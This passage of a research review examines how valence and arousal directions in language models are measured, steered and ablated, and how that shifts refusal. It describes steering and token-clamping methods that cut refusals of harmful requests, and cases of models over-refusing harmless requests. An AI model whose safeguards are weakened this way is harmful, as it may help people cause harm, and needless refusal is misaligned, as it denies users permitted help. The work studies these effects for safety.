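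Sun and colleagues therefore built each axis from several components. They asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to 1 for pleasantness (valence) and activation (arousal). Llama rated fear −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. Ridge regression then found the weighted mix of components that best matched the ratings, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. The axes matched the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. They then adjusted the two axes to be perpendicular.

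The 27 emotions form a rough circle when plotted on these axes, with joy and gratitude on one side and sadness and grief on the other. This circle resembles the circumplex, an arrangement of human emotions that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. The emotions formed similar circles in two Qwen3 models.

The figures of 0.97 and 0.87 measure how well the axes fit the same 27 ratings that produced them. A harder test compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks. This explanation is reasonable, but the arousal axis still has weaker support, and it is the axis that shifts refusal most consistently.

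Steering partly supports the arousal axis. On a five-point scale, pushing Llama towards high arousal raised the arousal of its writing by 0.50 and hardly changed its pleasantness, but pushing the other way lowered arousal by only 0.16. Valence steering moved pleasantness by about 0.75 in either direction. Although the two axes are at right angles inside the model, valence steering also raised arousal both times, by 0.49 when steering towards pleasant and 0.22 when steering towards unpleasant.

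van der Ben and colleagues looked for the same structure in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character felt the emotion but the story never named it. Both models then processed both sets of stories. At the best layer, the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, similar to the figure for Claude. These figures look lower than Sun and colleagues' 0.97, but the two aren't comparable, because van der Ben and colleagues did not fit their component to any ratings.

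Arousal replicated less well. The second component correlated with arousal at up to 0.45 when the models processed Gemma's stories, but at no more than 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from the stories. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 in a base version of Gemma 2, close to Claude's 0.66, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. Hollowell did not count this as a replication.

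Hollowell also found much of the emotion geometry in the model's token embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context. Arousal was again the exception. Part of the resemblance to human ratings may therefore come from the meanings of individual words rather than from inferences about what anyone in a story feels.

The direction that tracks valence can also change from layer to layer. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation passed 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, the correlation peaked early and, with Apertus's stories, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42. The overall arrangement of the 171 emotions stayed similar across Gemma's layers, so valence was probably still present along a different direction. A researcher who finds a valence direction in an early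 layer and removes it from a late one may be removing something other than valence.

### Adding and removing a direction

Let h be the residual stream at one token, and v a direction scaled to length 1. The formula for steering is

h′ = h + av

The number a, positive or negative, sets the strength. The same a can have a much larger effect in one model than in another. Sun and colleagues needed about seven times as much strength in the Qwen3 models as in Llama to get comparable changes in behaviour. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) accounts for such differences by scaling the strength to the size of each model's residual stream, up to a limit at which the text is still coherent.

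The formula for ablation is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v, the dot product, is the amount of v in h. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and researchers had extracted a fear direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from a set of stories. A user's frightening message gives h = (3, 1). The amount of v in h is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The result contains none of v, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.

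A later part of the model that reads only the first number still receives 1.44. That matters only if other messages leave a different value there. Suppose a calm message gives (1, 0.5), which contains 1.0 of the fear direction. Ablation leaves (0.4, −0.3). The first number is now 1.44 for the frightening message and 0.4 for the calm one, so the model could still respond to them differently. This difference remains because ablation removed only the fear direction found in the stories, and the line between these two messages points in a slightly different direction.

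With the same numbers, negative steering gives a different result from ablation. Subtracting 2.6v from every message leaves the frightening one with no fear, but takes the calm one from 1.0 to −1.6. In a real model, such a negative value doesn't always add the expected emotion. In *The Pain Axis*, subtracting the pain direction made models write both calm, relaxed statements and worried, alarmed ones.

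An emotion may occupy several directions, and directions for related emotions overlap. If researchers calculated the amounts of fear and nervousness separately and subtracted both, they would subtract the shared part twice. They avoid this by describing the whole subspace with directions of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another, called an orthonormal basis. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, ablation becomes

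h′ = h − VVᵀh

Vᵀh gives the amount of each direction in h, and multiplying by V turns those amounts back into a vector to subtract from h. If V has a single column, this is the same as the earlier formula.

Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. The main method in *The Pain Axis* changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the direction. Measurements during text generation confirmed that the direction was absent at every layer. Some of the study's other methods reduced it by only about 40%, so a null result from them would be hard to interpret.

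### Zero may not be neutral

In the example, ablation took the calm message from 1.0 to zero. If ordinary calm messages average 1.0, zero is below the neutral level of fear, and the model's later layers may rarely have received such a value. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) describes this problem at the last layer of eight models. The residual stream there clusters around a point far from zero, so a direction that partly points toward it is present even in unrelated text, and ablating that direction disturbs the model's processing of that text too.

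One remedy is to move the amount to its neutral average, c, instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h·v − c)v

With c = 1, the calm message doesn't change and the frightening one becomes (2.04, −0.28), so both contain the same amount of the direction. Dang and Ngo prefer to remove the common pattern from the direction before ablating it, which disturbs unrelated text less when the overlap is large.

Even the improved method removed little emotion from what the models wrote. Dang and Ngo tested directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid. Ablating one direction changed the judged emotion by only 2.9 points on average across the models and methods. Subtracting three times the amount present, which reverses the component along the direction instead of just removing it, eliminated 60% of the emotion's characteristic words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also substantially changed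 more than half of the models' answers to unrelated requests.

The anger direction made closing quotation marks more likely, apparently because angry characters shout. Removing it moved the anger from the dialogue to the narration. These experiments changed only the last layer, after the model had done nearly all its processing, and removing a direction in an earlier layer might have a larger effect. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that removing a model's "anger direction" removes its anger.

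### Removing seven dimensions of emotion from Qwen

The November 2026 study by Khan and colleagues is one of the few to remove a whole emotion subspace. They extracted directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 GoEmotions texts. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven emotions rather than the average of neutral texts. The eight directions then add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

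The models classified tweets as positive or negative. Removing the seven dimensions reduced accuracy by more than nine percentage points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions reduced it by less than one.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because removing a random direction changes a typical activation very little. Khan and colleagues measured the squared length of the change relative to the squared length of the original activation. In the smaller model, this was 4.66% for removing the emotion subspace and 0.77% for removing a random one. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%. Removing the emotion subspace might have had more effect simply because it changed the activations more.

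They therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet to match the size of the random removal, and repeated this with 50 random subspaces per model.

| Accuracy on 600 tweets (%) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Random subspace removed | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Emotion subspace reduced, matched for size | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Emotion subspace fully removed | 77.8 | 77.8 |

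With the sizes matched, the loss from removing the emotion subspace was 2.39 points greater than from removing a random one in the smaller model (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.67) and 1.10 points greater in the larger model (0.22 to 2.05). The evidence for the larger model is fragile because a stricter confidence interval included zero, although the difference remained significant after one correction for the study's eight comparisons. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

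The matched test involves only partial removal of the emotion component. The size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so shrinking it from 4.66% to 0.77% means removing only about 40% of the component in the smaller model. In the larger model, matching means removing about 20%. The result therefore shows that the models are more sensitive to small changes along emotion directions than along random ones. A fair control for full removal would need a larger random subspace, of about 42 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger.

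Even after full removal, both models scored 77.8%, where guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. This may be partly because Khan and colleagues changed only one layer, and only at the tokens of the tweet. Earlier layers could already have copied some of the sentiment to the tokens after the tweet, from which the model produces its answer.

It is also unclear whether the models lost emotion specifically. Khan and colleagues separately extracted a sentiment direction from tweets labelled positive or negative, and 57% to 59% of it lay inside the emotion subspace. Removing the subspace therefore removed much of the distinction between positive and negative. A model could use that distinction to classify tweets without using anything specific to fear, anger or joy.

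Fully removing the original subspace from the larger model lowered its score on the film reviews by 4.17 points, but removing the cleaned version lowered it by only 0.33. Much of the larger drop may have come from removing patterns that also occur in neutral text, although cleaning can discard useful information about sentiment too.

### Checking that the information is gone

Radwan reports much larger effects from removing a single valence direction at every layer and token. Accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which fell to chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points.

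However, this is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Radwan trained the probe on the intact model and kept it fixed while the model changed. The probe can therefore fail either because the information is gone or because it remains in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect.

Removing directions can make an existing probe fail even when a new probe can still recover the information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) removed from four models the directions that distinguish eleven languages. In three of the models, removing ten dimensions at a middle layer reduced the accuracy of a frozen probe, one trained before the removal and not updated, from near perfect to between 24% and 36%. New probes trained on the altered activations identified the language more than 99.7% of the time,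 at every layer and removal strength they tried.

After removing a fear subspace, researchers should likewise train a new probe on the altered activations and check whether it can recognise fear in texts that weren't used to find the subspace. If it can, and the model still refuses harmful requests, the model may be using the fear-related information that remains. A simple probe may also miss information that the model's later layers could still extract.

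Removal should also leave other information intact. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) removes patterns that reflect how tone and audience alter the expression of sentiment. A layer passes the paper's test only if the removal affects the intended information more than control removals do and preserves at least 95% of the general sentiment signal. An equivalent test for fear would check that the model can still recognise sadness and, above all, that it still represents a harmful request as harmful. Otherwise, a fall in refusals could result from damage to the model's representation of harm.

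### Choosing a control

Removing a random direction is a weak control, because most random directions carry little that the model uses. A stronger control repeats the whole extraction on the same texts with the labels shuffled, so that the texts labeled "fear" are a random mixture. The resulting subspace still reflects patterns in the model's real activity but shouldn't track fear. The study of tone and audience used both this control and random subspaces.

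The other control is to remove something else that is about as active as the target. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) switched off 26 internal features of Llama-3.3-70B that were associated with the model correcting itself after steering had pushed it off topic. As a control, it switched off other features that were active about as often and as strongly. Self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8% when the targeted features were switched off and rose slightly, to 4.2%, when the control features were. Experiments that remove a fear direction could use similar controls, such as directions for topics that appear as often and as strongly in the same messages.

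A control must also visibly change the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a direction reduced the number of replies that derailed from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second run. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in one run and 44 in the other, but the number that derailed stayed almost the same. A control that changes the text without changing the behaviour is much more informative than one with no visible effect.

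### Fluency and ability

A damaged model may stop refusing because it can no longer write coherent sentences. Automated judges don't reliably detect this, and different judges may rate the same garbled text as harmful or safe. In an experiment unrelated to emotion, Dang and Ngo gave two standard safety classifiers the same 120 garbled outputs. One classified 98.3% as harmful and the other 1.7%, although the two largely agreed about fluent text.

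Multiple-choice tests can miss damage too. Some of Dang and Ngo's interventions changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 0.7 points, yet one of them substantially altered 88% of a model's answers to harmless requests. Choosing one of four letters is much easier for a model than writing a paragraph. Researchers need to count garbled outputs separately and compare ordinary written answers before and after removal.

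Steering needs these checks as much as ablation does. When Sun and colleagues steered arousal in Llama at their highest strength, 29% to 71% of its outputs were abnormal. At less than half that strength, fewer than 2% were abnormal, and the model's scores on mathematics and following instructions dropped only slightly. This makes results at the lower strengths much easier to interpret.

### Testing whether the model used the information

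A probe that reads fear from a model's activity shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to remove it and measure the model's behaviour rather than the probe's accuracy.

Adding the direction can't replace this test. In Radwan's experiments, adding the valence direction influenced what Llama and Mistral models wrote, but not what Qwen and Gemma models wrote. Yet removing it hurt the probe's performance most in a Qwen model. Khan and colleagues found that adding any of the eight cleaned emotion directions shifted Qwen's preference between "positive" and "negative" as expected. They note that this shows the model is sensitive to these directions, not that it normally relies on them.

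Researchers can't tell whether removing a direction reduces a behaviour unless the intact model shows that behaviour. In *The Pain Axis*, removing pain directions changed almost nothing, but the intact models weren't expressing distress to begin with. They mostly agreed with the hostile user or stated that AI lacks human feelings. To test refusal, researchers need requests that the intact model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so that they can see whether refusals rise or fall.

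A null result is more convincing if the same removal clearly impairs something else that should depend on emotion. For example, researchers could remove a fear subspace and test whether the model can still tell which character in a story is afraid. If it can't, but it refuses harmful requests as often as before, that is good evidence that its refusals don't need the fear representation. If it can, the removal was probably incomplete, and the unchanged refusal rate is only weak evidence.

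## Refusal when valence and arousal are shifted

The most detailed evidence on emotion and refusal comes from Sun and colleagues, who steered models along valence and arousal axes and recorded how often the models refused. No published experiment appears to have removed a model's representation of fear, valence or arousal and then counted its refusals.

The experiment used three sets of requests. HarmBench contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse. OKTest and XSTest contain requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, so refusing them is a mistake. WildGuard, a separate model that detects refusals, classified the replies. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 86.5% of the HarmBench requests, about 20% of the OKTest requests and 8% of the XSTest requests.

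At the highest strength, raising arousal reduced Llama's refusals on HarmBench to about 5%, and lowering arousal increased its refusals on both OKTest and XSTest to 86%. Shifting valence produced a clear pattern only on XSTest, where steering towards unpleasant at two thirds of that strength raised refusals to 55% and steering towards pleasant lowered them to 2%.

Sun and colleagues repeated the steering with nine random directions, and refusals stayed within two or three percentage points of their usual rate. This suggests that arousal steering affects refusals more than steering of the same strength in an arbitrary direction would. However, three of the nine directions apparently lay within the valence-arousal plane. Any direction in that plane is a mixture of valence and arousal, so most such directions should change refusals if the two axes do. Sun and colleagues don't explain why these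 three had so little effect.

Random directions sometimes have a larger effect. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tested Llama-3.1-8B in *EmoRSS*, a study of why models refuse emotional users. Subtracting a random direction lowered the model's refusals of harmless requests by 5.7 points, about half as much as subtracting the refusal direction (10.9 points).

### Large effects and broken text

The largest changes in Llama's refusals come from the highest steering strength, at which many outputs were abnormal. Steering towards unpleasant produced the most abnormal outputs, at 84% to 94%. Some of the change in refusals may therefore be an effect of broken text.

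At strengths that left Llama's text intact, the effects on HarmBench were much smaller. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to 91.5%, and a weaker shift towards high arousal lowered it to 82.5%. At two thirds of the highest strength, raising arousal lowered the refusal rate to 59.5%. The rate then fell to about 5% over the last third of the range, where the text also deteriorated badly.

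The Qwen models give a cleaner picture, at least for the larger one.

| Model, on HarmBench | Refusals, arousal strongly lowered | Refusals, no steering | Refusals, arousal strongly raised | Abnormal outputs, arousal strongly raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 94% | 86.5% | about 5% | within 29–71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 0.5% |

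Qwen3-14B's refusals fell by 22.5 points while almost all of its text remained normal, so broken text can't explain the drop. This is the study's best evidence that arousal steering affects refusal. The drop required the much stronger steering that the Qwen3 models need, however, and Sun and colleagues give no random-direction results for Qwen at these strengths, so we don't know how much of it another direction would have produced.

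### More reluctant, but no better at recognising harm

When arousal was lowered at the highest strength, Llama refused about 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 86% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank from about 79 percentage points to 8. This does not fit greater sensitivity to harm, which would lead the model to refuse more harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

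Llama had become more likely to refuse almost any request, including harmless ones. Of the three quantities in the CNI model of human moral judgment, this most resembles a stronger preference for inaction, because greater sensitivity to norms would not have increased refusals of harmless requests.

Raising arousal made refusal less likely in all three models, which is also the opposite of what a simple emotional explanation of refusal predicts. On that explanation, a harmful request activates something like alarm, which pushes the model to refuse, as the fear pattern might push it to warn the Tylenol user. Alarm is an unpleasant, high-arousal state, so raising arousal should make refusal more likely.

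The results for valence on XSTest fit the emotional explanation better, since steering the model towards unpleasant valence increased refusals. But those requests were harmless, so the additional refusals were mistakes. Pleasant emotions also increase refusals, which an emotional account based on unpleasantness alone doesn't predict.

### Joy and excitement also increased refusals

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six individual emotion vectors on HarmBench. At two thirds of the highest strength, adding any of them raised refusals above the usual 86.5%:

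| Emotion added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 98.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Fear | 92.5% |

Fear had the smallest effect on refusal, and joy had a larger one. If refusal came from a fear-like reaction to danger, the order should have been nearly the reverse.

According to Sun and colleagues, each emotion vector is a mixture of valence and arousal, and the strength of its effect depends on the mixture. This doesn't explain the direction of the effect. Llama rated excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, on scales from −1 to 1. Raising arousal lowered refusals on HarmBench, and raising valence lowered them on XSTest. Adding excitement should therefore have lowered refusals, unless the vector contains something other than valence and arousal.

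It does contain something else. Because each emotion vector is a difference from neutral texts, it splits into two parts. For excitement:

v(excitement) = (excitement average − average of all emotions) + (average of all emotions − neutral average)

The second part is the same for every emotion and reflects whatever distinguishes emotional texts from neutral ones. Adding a joy, anger or fear vector therefore adds this shared part too. But Sun and colleagues centred the emotion vectors before building the valence and arousal axes. This subtracted the shared part, so the axes describe only how emotions differ from one another.

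If the shared part increases refusals, all six vectors could do so even though raising arousal reduces them. The model might refuse more when its activity resembles its activity on emotional text of any kind. Sun and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could easily do so by steering with the shared part alone, and then with a vector from texts that differ from neutral ones in some unemotional way, such as legal documents. If the legal vector also increased refusals, emotion would not be the explanation.

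Experiments with emotional wording give this idea some support. Miao and colleagues added a first-person emotional statement before requests from four public benchmarks, without changing the requests themselves. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. In one example, the model reassured the emotional user but did not answer the request.

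The refusal rate for harmful requests did not change consistently. The models had complied with at most 1.6% of these requests to begin with, so there was little room for refusals to increase.

Sun and colleagues placed negative sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", before the requests in their benchmarks. The sentence that moved Llama's activity furthest towards low valence and low arousal increased refusals by 30%. Other emotional prompts may reduce refusals, since Miao and colleagues cite research in which stressful material made models comply with harmful requests more often.

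### Undoing the effect of emotional wording

Miao and colleagues also tried to cancel the effect. They estimated how emotional wording changes the internal features most closely associated with refusal, then subtracted the average change. Subtracting it at its original size lowered refusals of harmless emotional requests by 2.6 points in Llama and 4.9 points in Qwen. A random direction of the same size lowered them by 1.8 points in both models, so the targeted correction was only slightly better in Llama.

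A correction many times larger lowered refusals of the harmless requests to 7.3% in both models. Llama still complied with no harmful requests, while Qwen's compliance with them rose from 0.5% to 2.1%. However, Llama had refused 17.2% of the harmless requests when they contained no emotional statement. Because the larger correction pushed refusals well below that rate, it must have done more than cancel the effect of emotion.

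The correction also made the models less warm. In each model, about 30% of the answers that had both acknowledged the user's feelings and addressed the request became plain answers.

This experiment leaves the model's representation of emotion largely intact, so it isn't the missing removal test. Miao and colleagues chose the features for their connection to refusal, not to emotion, and after the correction the model could still represent the user as frightened. The experiment shows that emotional wording shifts activity related to refusal, and that reversing enough of this shift makes the model answer more often. It doesn't show how the model would respond to an ordinary harmful request if it could not represent fear.

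### Do words such as "can't" explain the effect?

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion steering affects refusal by changing how likely individual words are, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals and compliant replies tend to start differently. In their tests, "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and none of its compliant replies, while "Here" began 19.1% of the compliant replies. On their account, words such as "can't" and "sorry" lie towards the unpleasant, calm side of the valence-arousal plane, so lowering arousal makes them more likely. Once a reply has begun with "I can't", the model usually continues with a refusal.

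The probabilities of the first word fit this account well.

| Change in arousal (Llama, HarmBench) | Probability that the reply starts with a refusal word | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered, −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Lowered, −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| Raised, +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Raised, +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

At +0.30, the log-odds of a refusal word against a compliance word fell by an average of 5.63, equivalent to dividing the odds by about 280. Yet the refusal rate fell by only 27 points, because many requests had started with very high odds of refusal.

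But the two columns of percentages would rise and fall together under almost any explanation of refusal. A model that is already going to refuse will probably start with "I can't". Steering could change how harmful the request appears to the model, and that could change its choice of words. To show that the words themselves affect refusal, researchers have to manipulate them directly.

Sun and colleagues did this with a method called clamping. At each step of a reply, a language model scores every possible next token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Sun and colleagues recorded the first-step scores of 21 tokens typical of refusals or compliant replies, then held those scores fixed at every later step.

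Without steering, clamping the selected tokens lowered refusals from 86.5% to 26%, while clamping 21 random tokens had no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the model being able to reinforce the selected tokens as it generates the reply.

The drop is large, but clamping may do more than block refusal words. "I" usually has a high score at the first step, since 83.4% of refusals begin with it. Keeping that score high makes the model likely to write "I" again in the middle of a sentence, which could garble the reply so that it isn't counted as a refusal. The random tokens are a weak control for this because most of them would have low scores at the first step, and holding an unlikely word at a low score changes little. A better control would clamp words that are just as common at the start of a reply but unrelated to refusing. Sun and colleagues don't report how many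 of the clamped replies were garbled.

They then clamped the word scores while lowering arousal slightly. Without clamping, this steering had raised refusals from 86.5% to 90%. With clamping, it raised them from 26% to 44%.

| Llama, HarmBench | No steering | Arousal slightly lowered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal word scores | 86.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 points |
| 21 typical words clamped | 26.0% | 44.0% | 18.0 points |

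In Sun and colleagues' figures, steering added far more refusals with the words' scores clamped than without, although clamping reduced the total number of refusals. This contradicts their claim that clamping makes the steering effect collapse. Comparing percentage points is slightly unfair because a rate of 86.5% has little room to rise, but comparing odds gives the same result. Steering multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.4 without clamping and by 2.2 with it.

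This suggests that steering also affects refusal in ways other than raising these words' scores as the reply develops. It may, for example, change how the model interprets the request or favour other ways of declining, such as "I'm unable to". The test isn't decisive, because the researchers may have recorded the clamped scores while steering was on. If so, steering would still have influenced the words' scores throughout the reply. Clamping them at their *unsteered* values would remove that influence. Sun and colleagues say that the word-level account may be incomplete.

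Other evidence for their account is also modest. Refusals fell by about 2% when they removed the top 50 neurons that promote refusal words, and by about 5% when they removed the top 500. Removing random neurons changed refusals by at most half a percent.

Sun and colleagues also found that refusal and compliance words differed, on average, about three times as much in valence as in arousal. Yet arousal controlled refusal more reliably than valence did, the reverse of what we would expect if steering worked mainly by changing these words' scores directly. The paper also reports an angle between the two groups of words that would make arousal the larger difference, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

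The wording of a refusal can also change without the model providing harmful help. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined Gemma-2-9B, in which late layers contain features for apologies, regret and safety warnings. Removing part of the refusal direction at one of these layers reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 20 out of 20 to 15. Three of the other five replies deflected the request. The model often switched from "I cannot" to statements such as "This is a dangerous request", or discussed the law and the risks, still without providing the harmful content. A refusal classifier could count some of these replies as failures to refuse. A study of emotion and harm avoidance therefore needs to record both whether the model provided harmful help and whether it used refusal language.

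### Refusal changes under unrelated steering too

Steering for traits with no obvious connection to harm also changes refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and hallucination, and gave each model 100 harmful requests. When the prompts included no attempt to trick the model, steering changed the share of unsafe replies by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering for a single trait typically changed it by less than 15 points. Some of the same vectors also changed how often models refused harmless requests.

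Llama's refusals changed by 4 or 5 points when Sun and colleagues steered arousal at strengths that left the text intact. Steering for an arbitrary trait can produce a change of about that size, so this result doesn't suggest a special connection between emotion and refusal. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, requests and measures. The change of 22.5 points in Qwen3-14B is harder to explain this way, though it came from very strong steering.

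A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected compliance with harmful requests. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models comply with more of them, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them comply with fewer.

Li and colleagues found that the overlap between each steering vector and the refusal direction better predicted the change in unsafe replies. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors pointing towards refusal made these models safer, and vectors pointing away from it made them less safe. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

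However, removing the part of the steering vectors that overlapped with the refusal direction usually reduced their effect on unsafe replies by only 15% to 25%, so most of the effect must have come from elsewhere. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may turn the remaining change back into a change in refusal. Sun and colleagues found that the valence-arousal plane is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, but this small overlap doesn't rule out a similar unintended effect in the arousal results.

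Even steering a model toward a file format can affect refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The share of direct harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully rose from zero to 11.5%.

A push toward JSON formatting can weaken Llama's refusals by making the model more likely to begin its reply in a way that leads to an answer. This doesn't show that refusals normally depend on the model's representation of JSON. Likewise, a change in refusal when arousal is shifted doesn't show that refusals normally depend on the model's representation of arousal.

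In the two models they examined, Xiong and colleagues found that steering affected word probabilities most in the first few words of the reply, which resembles the account of Sun and colleagues. Steering also moved the internal representations of many harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. If arousal steering does both, it could still increase or decrease refusals after researchers had clamped the typical refusal words.

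A steering vector's unwanted effect on refusal may be separable from its effect on the trait that researchers meant to change. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), adjusting the vectors restored safety in three models while preserving the intended behaviour. Researchers could test this for arousal by removing the part of the axis that changes refusal and checking whether the rest still makes the model's writing calmer or more excited. If it did, the change in refusal would be a side effect of the particular vector rather than a consequence of arousal itself.

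*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines the same concern for steering during training. It evaluates the method by measuring refusal on three safety benchmarks, because a method can change its target as intended and also alter refusal.

### Why steering can't show that refusal needs emotion

The steering results show that a strong enough shift along the arousal axis changes how often a model refuses, and in Qwen3-14B this happens without damaging its text. They don't show how much arousal contributes to refusal when nobody is steering the model. An ordinary harmful request may barely change the model's activity along that axis.

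To help settle this, researchers could compare the unsteered model's arousal component on requests it refuses and on similar requests it answers. If the difference were tiny compared with the amount that steering adds, the large steering effects would be weak evidence about ordinary refusals. If the difference were substantial, researchers could remove it and see whether the model's decisions changed.

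Lowering arousal differs from removing it because negative steering can push the model past neutral. Llama's extra refusals may come from unusually low arousal, and a model with no arousal information might refuse as often as it did before.

The closest removal experiment is in *The Pain Axis*, which removed pain directions from 25 models. It also removed directions for fear and negative emotion, both separately and together with pain. Each model then replied to 100 conversations containing insults, rejection, manipulation and accusations of moral failure. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before.

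These conversations were hostile towards the model, and the experiment did not measure whether it would refuse to help someone cause harm. The unchanged replies are therefore only weak evidence that the same edits would not change refusal. Testing the edited models on HarmBench and XSTest would measure this directly.

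## What the decision to refuse depends on

Steering can change how often a model refuses without showing how the model normally decides whether to refuse. Most research on that decision starts from the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, by subtracting the model's average activity after harmless instructions from its average after harmful ones.

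Removing this direction at every layer and token stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. The direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models, which no one has shown for any representation of emotion.

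Later work found that a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of 11 kinds of refusal, found that a model declining an unsafe request uses a different direction from one declining a task it can't do. Some components of refusal also remained after ablation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal stopped refusal while keeping the text coherent. Removing one direction reversed 4% of refusals, while removing another eliminated 88% only by making the text incoherent.

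### The angle between refusal and emotion

Sun and colleagues measured the angle between Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction and the plane formed by its valence and arousal axes. It was 86.5 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap at all. The share of the refusal direction that lies in the plane is the square of the cosine of this angle:

cos²(86.5°) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a randomly oriented plane would contain about 0.05% of the direction on average. The actual overlap is larger but still tiny, and chance overlaps are also larger in practice because real activity is concentrated in fewer directions. The overlapping part points towards unpleasant and calm.

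Emotion could still affect refusal, because the refusal direction represents the outcome of the decision and may look nothing like the representations that cause it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, explains why a small overlap is especially hard to interpret at the token where a chat model settles on its reply. In OLMo-3, activity at that token varies along only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request. Known moral directions overlapped with other moral directions there by 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions could reach 0.557. Because the test doesn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones at that token, it can't show that moral content is absent, and a test for emotion could have the same problem.

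The angle is still useful for planning a removal experiment. Ablating valence and arousal in Llama would remove almost none of the refusal direction. If refusals then changed, researchers could largely rule out accidental deletion of part of the refusal signal as the cause.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

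Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, activity mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. They took the harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second.

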